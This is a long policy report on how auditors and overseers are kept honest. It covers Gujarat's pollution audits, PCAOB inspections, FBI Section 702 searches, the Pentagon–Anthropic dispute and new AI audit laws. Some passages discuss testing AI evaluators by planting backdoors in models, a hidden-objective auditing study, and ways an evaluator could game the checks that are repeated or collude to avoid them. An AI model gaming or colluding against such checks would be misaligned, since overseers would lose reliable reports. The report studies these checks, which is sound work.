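A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This result is less certain than the one for false reports. Its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings.

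The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They probably did so because the regulator treated large violations more severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate reports thus seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

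### Which of the changes mattered

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would take sixteen groups of only about 30 plants each. Some of the changes would probably also have failed on their own. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no back-checks could have taken the extra money without reporting more truthfully. An auditor who faced back-checks but still relied on plants for work would have kept a reason to be lenient.

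Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell gradually during the first year, as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also helped, since auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after being back-checked at one. Higher income alone doesn't explain the results, because audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money whichever plant they were visiting.

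The auditors sent their reports only to the plant and the regulator, so none of this depended on the public. The experiment supports the critics who would start with how auditors are hired and paid, and it shows that a confidential check can work. The researchers didn't test publication, which might have improved the results further. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge, because the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years per plant, and this had not kept them honest, which is a reason to doubt that rotation is enough while the company being audited still does the hiring.

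### Inspections of American audit firms

Companies listed on US stock exchanges still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but since the Enron scandal the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected those firms. It inspects the largest every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors select audits that look risky, read the working papers and question the staff. The board then publishes the serious deficiencies, meaning cases where the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion.

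The public sees only part of what the inspectors find. *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, describes an early decision not to name the companies whose audits were deficient. By law, the board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls private if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

Inspection and publication usually go together, which makes it hard to tell which of them improves audits. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) separates the two. The board also inspects foreign audit firms that have at least one client registered in the United States. Shroff compared those firms' other clients, which American rules didn't cover, with similar companies in the same countries whose auditors had not been inspected. On average, the board published its report 863 days after the inspection.

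The clients' accounts became more reliable soon after the inspection, and publishing the inspection report brought no further improvement. But the clients' long-term debt and investment rose only after the report came out, by 11.5% and 10.9% respectively. The inspection seems to have changed how the auditors worked, and publication seems to have given lenders a reason to trust the result.

But the auditors knew that a public report would follow, so fear of publication may have caused some of the early improvement, and a permanently secret inspection might have had less effect. Shroff also had to judge the accounts with statistical models instead of repeating the audits, and the board did not select auditors for inspection at random. The later version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019), reports that companies raised more capital after their auditor received a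 report without deficiencies. The effect was larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. This fits the suggestion from the case of Washington's police that new scrutiny adds little where supervision is already strong.

Auditors can also relax after passing an inspection. The accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia found in *The impact of the PCAOB individual engagement inspection process* that after a bad result, auditors put more effort into the inspected audit and into others run by the same office or partner. The client was also more likely to change auditors. But Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* reports that after a clean result, the quality of the audit fell the next year, and the hours spent on it fell the year after that. Aobdia notes that passing makes another inspection of the same audit less likely the following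 year. In Gujarat, passing a back-check did not make the next one less likely, because every reading had the same one-in-five chance of being checked.

Audit firms also inspect their own work, often on a predictable schedule. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that end up being inspected, which improves their chance of a good rating. An evaluator that knew which of its tests someone would repeat could likewise concentrate its effort on those tests.

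Research is divided on whether publication should go further. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper from the board's own economists and research fellows, finds that share prices respond to inspection results only when investors can link them to a particular company. Naming the companies would therefore give investors more to act on. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023) are less favourable to disclosure in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*. In their theoretical model, monitors work hardest for their reputation when it is middling, presumably because one more careful job does less for an excellent or ruined reputation. Verifiable disclosure reveals what a monitor is like and so removes the incentive. They would have the regulator publish after a random delay, or publish only imprecise information. Aobdia's auditors did relax after good results, which fits the model, but the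 lower risk of inspection explains that at least as well.

### When the inspector may have changed

In August 2026 the board published its latest results for the four largest audit firms. It found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024, and 8% in 2025. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, interprets the decline as a sign of meaningful progress.

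George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for twelve years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the latest four were dated from May 21 to July 22. Ernst & Young's came last, with a deficiency rate that had fallen from 28% to 5%. Kramer thinks firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed.

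Kramer has no direct evidence of this and calls any answer speculative. His odds rule out chance in drawing the sample, but the inspectors may have changed which audits they chose, and he wants Congress to ask about that too. The firms may also have improved. The published rates can't show whether audits got better or inspectors became more lenient, because they would fall in the same way in either case. The draft reports might show which happened, but the law keeps them confidential. Kramer notes that the audited companies can ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final versions, and that Congress could probably demand the drafts.

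Another solution, based on Gujarat's back-checks, would be for a separate team to re-inspect a random sample of the board's cases. That would be harder in accounting than in pollution control, where two honest chemists should get much the same reading from the same waste pipe. Honest inspectors could disagree about whether an auditor had enough evidence, and *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that auditors typically attribute inspectors' findings to differences in professional judgment.

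### Planting a flaw for the monitor to find

Repeating an auditor's work costs money, and the person who repeats it may be lazy or corrupt too. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), the economist David Rahman proposed a way to test a monitor without hiring another one. In his example, a restaurant owner named Ann is too busy to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills, so she employs Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to check.

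In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

An AI evaluator could work under a similar contract. Suppose a public fund hires it to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A thorough test costs the evaluator $50,000. The fund secretly arranges for a backdoor in one model out of five, chosen at random. The fund pays $300,000 if the evaluator reports a backdoor in one of those models, $75,000 if it reports that one of the others is clean, and nothing for a wrong answer. The table also shows a flat fee of $120,000, which would cost the fund the same on average. The figures are invented.

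| What the evaluator does | Average profit with a flat fee | Average profit with planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model and reports the result | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Reports "clean" without testing | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Reports "backdoor" without testing | $120,000 | $60,000 |

Someone who always reports "clean" is right four times in five and earns 0.8 × $75,000, or $60,000, on average. Someone who always reports a backdoor earns the same average, because they are right one time in five and 0.2 × $300,000 is also $60,000. Only an evaluator who does the test can collect both kinds of payment, which together average $120,000 before costs. As in Rahman's formula, the rarer the case, the larger the payment for identifying it correctly. If the fund planted a backdoor in only one model in a hundred, the reward for finding it would have to be $6 million.

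The contract also gives some protection against bribery. Suppose the developer will pay for a "clean" report. An honest evaluator would still collect that money on the four models in five that are clean, so lying would earn it an extra bribe only on the one that isn't. Honesty therefore remains more profitable as long as the bribe is below $50,000. The promise of several years' repeat business could easily be worth more than that to an evaluator.

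Under the contract as written, an evaluator who finds a real backdoor that the fund didn't plant earns nothing for reporting it. This flaw matters more for AI than for a till. To fix it, the fund would have to add a rule, such as paying the larger sum whenever a second evaluator can reproduce the finding.

The scheme is also hard to keep secret. In a version of the model with a worker and a supervisor, the employer sometimes tells the worker to slack off and pays the supervisor for noticing. Rahman concedes that the worker could tell the supervisor about the instruction, and both could then avoid any effort. A developer's engineers would probably have to install the backdoor, so they could warn a friendly evaluator in the same way. The fund might do better to add fabricated entries to the logs the evaluator reads, if it could do this without the developer's help. Rahman also argues that the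 worker can't run the scheme, because he would have a reason to avoid paying the supervisor. By the same reasoning, a developer should not choose which flaws to plant for its own evaluator.

Rahman's paper is theoretical, but he notes that many organisations already do something like this. Airport security agencies project images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand in the full amount. These cases show that such tests are practical, though Rahman does not measure how much they improve the work of inspectors or officers. Duflo and colleagues regard their back-checks as a good substitute for such tests, because pollution varies enough from day to day that an auditor can't guess the right reading.

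### Auditors whom AI companies choose

AI evaluators have much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors did, because the developer usually chooses them. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, is under less pressure but still depends on the developer for access. Paying evaluators from a central pool would therefore help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, unless developers also had to give full access to the evaluators assigned to them.

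A low fee can still be a useful warning that an auditor is doing too little testing. Before anyone repeated a measurement in Gujarat, the low prices already suggested that auditors were skipping some. Even the most basic audit in Brundage and colleagues' plan would cost roughly $300,000 or more, so a $50,000 version would probably include very little testing. Fees are no help in judging evaluators that charge nothing because donors support them.

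Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same work, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and a team that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that specialises in hacking. A lottery would also have to exclude evaluators with ties to a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI companies. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without a regulator.

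Back-checks look easier to adapt. If an evaluator falsified five results and a second party repeated a random fifth of all the evaluator's results, the second party would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) of repeating at least one of the falsified ones. The second party would need the same version of the model, with the same settings and safeguards, so the developer would have to preserve a copy.

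Honest evaluators will also disagree by chance. A model that succeeds at a hacking task 30% of the time will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, and at least five times about as often. A single mismatch would prove little, so the second party would have to run many attempts or compare many tasks. In Gujarat, the researchers averaged over several pollutants before they judged an auditor. Repetition would not settle questions that depend on judgment, such as whether a company's safety staff have enough authority.

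No published trial appears to have tested any of these arrangements on AI auditors, for example by assigning evaluators to developers by lottery, or paying them according to a back-check, and then measuring how truthfully they reported. Existing experiments, such as Goyal and colleagues' tests of inside access, mostly concern what auditors can find. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The flaw was planted, much like Rahman's, but the teams had good reason to report what they found, and an evaluator hoping for another contract may have less.

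Even truthful reports might not change how developers behave. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. But a developer that gets a bad report from the American government's voluntary tests can often release the model anyway.

There are too few evaluators for a trial like Gujarat's, but researchers could randomise the reviewers within one evaluator. The evaluator might have its staff review a thousand records of what AI agents did, and tell a randomly chosen group of them to expect back-checks. This could show whether back-checks make reviewers more accurate, but not whether the organisation's directors would soften the final report to keep a client.

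## Whether exposure has restrained government agencies

Exposing a government agency's misuse of power restrains the agency only if judges, legislators, senior officials or the people it has wronged act on what they learn. Two American cases are documented well enough to show who acted and when. In one, the FBI searched intercepted communications for information about Americans without good reason. In the other, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of its models.

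These cases can't show how often exposure works, because they are the ones that became public. Suppose an agency makes an improper demand of ten companies. Nine give in quietly, while the tenth sues and wins. Outsiders see one demand and one remedy, although the agency got its way nine times in ten. But the order of events in a well-documented case can still rule out some explanations. Publicity can't have caused a reform that came before it, unless officials expected the publicity.

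### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies order American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, approves the categories of intelligence and the agencies' rules once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

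If a target in Geneva writes to a cousin in Chicago, the agencies get the cousin's replies too. FBI staff can search the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address and read the results without a warrant. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. In 2025 it used 7,413 search terms for Americans. It estimates that 3,934 of these concerned targets or subjects of its investigations, and that it used 786 mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a possible hacking victim.

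The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the rules for these searches. A search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make it likely to find some, and be no broader than necessary. FBI staff broke these rules many thousands of times. They searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the donor search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but reviewers found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the search terms.

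The donors could not have complained, because the FBI does not normally tell people that it has searched for them. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found the violations by reviewing samples of the FBI's search records, and the court's rules required them to report each one. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The government published an edited version of the ruling a year later.

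### Why the number of searches fell

The FBI has published two kinds of count of its Section 702 searches. The older one includes repeated searches, while the newer one counts each search term once, however often staff used it. The wiki article *FBI Section 702 query violations* gives the older figures, and the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the newer ones.

| Year to November | With repeats | Without repeats | Main changes during the year |
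|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.4 million | – | Software stops searching Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve large batches |
| 2022 | 204,000 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; a tool that searched many databases loses access |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 | A new law requires approval before each search for an American |
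| 2025 | – | 7,413 | – |

Comparing 3.4 million with 119,383 would exaggerate the fall, because leaving out repeats alone reduced the 2022 figure by about two-fifths. The year 2021 was also unusual, with about 1.9 million searches that the government attributed to foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure. Without those, the fall from 2021 to 2022 would have been about 86% instead of 94%.

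A change in the software probably explains much of the rest. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Someone checking a name across many databases could break surveillance law without knowing it, and threatening punishment would have done little to prevent that. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so users had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, because a single mistake in a batch could produce thousands of violations.

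Most of the publicity came too late to explain these changes. The FBI's counts first appeared in spring 2022, and the public learned of the donor search in May 2023. The court's 2018 ruling had been public since October 2019, but in November 2020 the court found that violations were "more pervasive than was previously believed".

Officials may still have acted because they expected publicity. On April 22, 2021, Attorney General Merrick Garland cited the November ruling in a memo in which he told the FBI to resolve any systemic errors, and the government published the ruling four days later. But officials also had to satisfy the court, which can refuse to approve the programme's rules. In February 2025, the court rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because two agencies' rules did not spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended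 the rules and won approval seven weeks later. Neither decision became public until August, so the court secured the change without publicity.

Publicity probably mattered more in Congress, which has to renew Section 702 periodically. By the 2024 renewal, the searches for protesters and donors were public. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The law that passed turned many of the FBI's own reforms into legal duties. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. Congress receives confidential reports of violations, so it might have acted without publicity, but campaigners could hardly have pressed for a warrant without knowing about the misuse.

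The count fell by another 90% in the year to November 2024. The new approval rule can't have caused the whole drop, because it came into force almost five months into that year. The FBI had also removed surveillance data from its multi-database search tool in September 2023.

Publishing totals does not seem to reduce searches on its own. ODNI also reports a combined figure for the National Security Agency, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which were not subject to the new approval rule. That figure rose from 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, then fell slightly to 7,724 in 2025. The comparison is loose because these agencies do different work from the FBI, but it counts against the idea that publication brought the FBI's figures down. The increase was also far too small to suggest that the FBI's searches had moved to these agencies.

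### Fewer searches and less misuse

Misuse seems to have fallen along with the number of searches. Before 2024 the Justice Department checked only a fraction of the FBI's searches. It then began checking every search the FBI labelled as concerning an American, and found far fewer violations than before, mostly slips such as typing errors. *Section 702 By the Numbers* puts compliance at 98.9%. At that rate, about 80 of the searches in 2025 would have broken the rules.

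The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General is more cautious. It studied only one year and relied on the reviewers' judgments instead of examining individual searches. It also found that a filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track, so the official counts may be too low. The audits also depend on how searches are labelled, and in 2021 FBI staff mislabelled more than 60,000 of them. Over 90% of those searches concerned Americans but were not labelled that way.

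Several FBI and Justice Department officials also worried that staff were now avoiding searches they should run. ODNI attributes the low numbers partly to "individual caution". A published total counts a search that finds a terrorist the same as one that invades a donor's privacy, so an agency that wants a lower total can run fewer of both.

Some of the safeguards have since weakened. The FBI's internal audit office has long had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025, a month after staff learned that the FBI would abolish the post. The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches, but it did not exclude Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, because the FBI classed his appointment as a career one even though he had not been a career FBI employee. He declined an interview with the inspector general. Congress set the duty to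 audit every search to end by April 20, 2026.

In March 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) revealed the latest increase, citing a letter the FBI had sent to Congress. The next month, ODNI reported that the number had "increased slightly". The total is still tiny compared with earlier years, but a 35% rise is not slight, and readers could tell only because ODNI's report also gave the figures.

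Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026. Refusing to renew the law is Congress's strongest sanction, but so far it has not stopped any collection. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets that approval stand until it expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and ODNI asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil-society groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill and asked for a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled either question by November 18.

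### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The FBI's searches stayed secret until officials disclosed them, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was public almost from the start. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

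Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that on March 3 Hegseth determined Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon took most of its reasons from a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and its weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael doubted that the Pentagon could rely on Anthropic to keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding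 and said that it had no remote "kill switch".

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since a military can't easily plan around a supplier that might object to a lawful mission. But it could have ended the contract and bought another company's model. It also restricted what its contractors could use, which harmed Anthropic more than losing the contract would have. If officials did this to punish a critic, they abused a power that Congress gave them to protect military systems.

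### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one of the designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

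On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a 2018 law on supply-chain security covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as required, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, so it could pose this risk even without a kill switch. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

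Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that the term covers deliberate subversion, not restrictions that a company openly states and enforces.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, because the law in that case defines supply-chain risk more narrowly. In the same dispute, then, a designation under one law was unlawful and a designation under another was lawful. Even full exposure may not restrain officials if the law gives them enough discretion.

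On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

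### Publicity, litigation and bargaining power

Publicity did not make the Pentagon back down. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the open dispute began in February, when President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3, after more than three months of public argument. Making the accusation publicly may even have made it harder to withdraw.

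Litigation achieved more, since a judge cancelled one of the two designations, but it was slow. The 180 days for removing Claude ran out on September 2, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The Pentagon also had to disclose its reasons, and it sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, more than two weeks after the decision. Those reasons then helped the Pentagon win in Washington. One argument for requiring disclosure is that it can reveal good reasons for an overseer's decision as well as bad ones.

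Anthropic's bargaining power seems to have helped it with the White House. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that Anthropic and the White House worked closely together during the court fight, and that Trump told Axios he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. No court had ordered this cooperation, but the government had its own reasons for it, since Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Pentagon still kept defending its label in court, so bargaining power had not removed the label either.

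Smaller organisations would have fewer options. An AI evaluator with twenty employees probably has nothing the government badly needs and no money for two lawsuits. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If that company accepts them, there will be no lawsuit, and the public may never learn that the company wanted limits of its own.

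### The director who lasted four days

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as head of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in April 2026, four days after he started. In the August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The timing fits, since Hegseth had designated the company a risk the month before, but a common belief isn't evidence of what officials were thinking. They may have worried about a former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's models, although they could have kept him out of those tests.

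The press reported the removal that month, with no visible effect. Chris Fall took over and left in July, and Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, became acting director. It is unclear whether Fall resigned or the White House ousted him, because Khanna says both in his letter. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have publicly given the reasons Khanna asked for.

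Nobody could force officials to explain why the testing centre's head was removed. The surveillance court reviews the FBI's rules every year, and Anthropic could sue, but no judge routinely reviews a removal like this one. Khanna could ask questions, but as a member of the minority party he could not issue a subpoena. As with the June export-control directive, outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was ordinary or retaliatory without knowing the officials' reasons.

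Congress could require officials to explain such a dismissal in advance, as it already does for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without doing so. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

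## What new AI laws require of auditors and agencies

The law sets rules for how a president can dismiss an inspector general, but no comparable rules cover most of the people who oversee AI. Several governments have recently passed or begun to enforce laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws mostly specify what developers must record and disclose, and they place fewer duties on auditors and very few on agencies.

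In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check developers. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors.

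The table compares these laws with the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and with an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026.

| Regime | Who must keep a record | Who chooses the overseer | Who can see the record | Who can publish it | Who can punish the overseer for misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers | The law names a state agency | State officials, who may share incident reports with lawmakers and other agencies | Developers publish their safety plans; incident reports are exempt from records requests | Nobody, under this law |
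| California SB 813 | Approved verification organisations | The state approves them; developers may hire them | A state agency and the legislature | No duty to publish their yearly reports | The state agency, by withdrawing approval |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, for ten years | The developer | The developer, and the state agency if it investigates | The state publishes the register; no duty to publish audits or complaints | The state agency, by removal from the register; other authorities on referral |
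| Illinois SB 315 | Developers, while the model is in use and for five years after | The developer | The developer sees the full audit; officials are entitled to a redacted one | The developer, with redactions | Nobody, under this law |
| White House accord | Companies | The company | A committee of the company's board | No known duty to publish | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Developers | The Act names the Commission, which can appoint experts | The Commission and its experts; a company can see the file on its own case | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | No penalty for officials in the Act; EU courts can annul decisions |

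Virginia is missing from the table because its law, HB 797, only ordered a study. The version summarised in Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026) would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence. Under the enacted version, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission was to report by November 1, 2026 on whether such a scheme was feasible. Lawmakers set aside $25,000 for the work. No report appears to be public as of early December.

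### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. An auditor that charges $500,000 a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years risks losing $2.5 million if its report is unfavorable. Gujarat's pollution auditors faced the same pressure before the experiment there.

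The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means checking whether it has followed its own safety plan. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, but the developer sets the thresholds. A developer with an undemanding plan could therefore get an excellent report. The audit is better suited to catching a developer that promised strict tests and skipped them.

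Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, without redactions. However, the developer can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These restrictions make theft harder, but they also make it harder to check the auditor's work. A second auditor repeating the audit would have little to compare results with, and an honest auditor accused of carelessness would have little evidence to defend herself. By contrast, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

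An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. None of the other laws gives the public as much information about an individual audit. The developer makes the redactions, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

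State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. Without the full report, they can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing, a weakness similar to one in Brundage and colleagues' plan. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

Lawmakers evidently expected officials to get some full audit reports, because they exempted those reports, and any auditors' working papers that officials hold, from freedom-of-information requests. They added the exemption to a long list that already covered recordings from police body cameras. The list allows any release of those recordings that the state's body-camera law authorises, but it has no similar exception for AI audits.

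The Act's penalties apply to developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to hire an auditor, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. An auditor who signed a false report would face no penalty under the Act, although ordinary fraud law might apply.

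### A register of auditors in California

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Much of what METR and similar groups do, such as measuring whether a model can hack, may fall outside that definition.

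A registered auditor can't audit its own work or assign anyone to an audit who helped run the audited activity at the company in the previous 12 months. It also has to list what it didn't examine and any important gaps in its access. A similar list made METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack more useful, because readers could see what OpenAI had kept out of scope. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the company.

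People may not negotiate for a job with a company while working on its audit. One evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company in November 2026, which would have broken this rule if the law had covered the assessment. The evaluator could still have taken the job the day after the assessment ended. An earlier version of the bill would have required a 12-month wait, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. A wait would have made it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a job, but it might also have discouraged some of the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

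The law also lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and it protects audit staff who do so. The agency must keep each complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. The agency does not have to investigate or publish the complaint. Keeping unproven complaints private is fair to auditors, since a competitor could invent one, but the law doesn't require the agency to publish complaints it upholds either. If the agency removed an auditor from the register, future clients might never learn why.

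The law treats accountants differently. Licensed accountants and their firms meet its independence standards if they follow their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that one has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The exemption spares firms from complying with two sets of rules, and it probably gives the large accounting firms an advantage over small AI specialists. Accountancy also has a longer record of disciplining its members. But its rules did not prevent the Enron scandal, and an accountancy board may not recognize a careless test of an AI model.

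SB 813 adds a voluntary seal of approval. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must decide how auditors can qualify as verification organisations and when it will suspend them. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and security lapses, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Approved organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in people who understand the technology, but also gives companies a say in how the state chooses their auditors.

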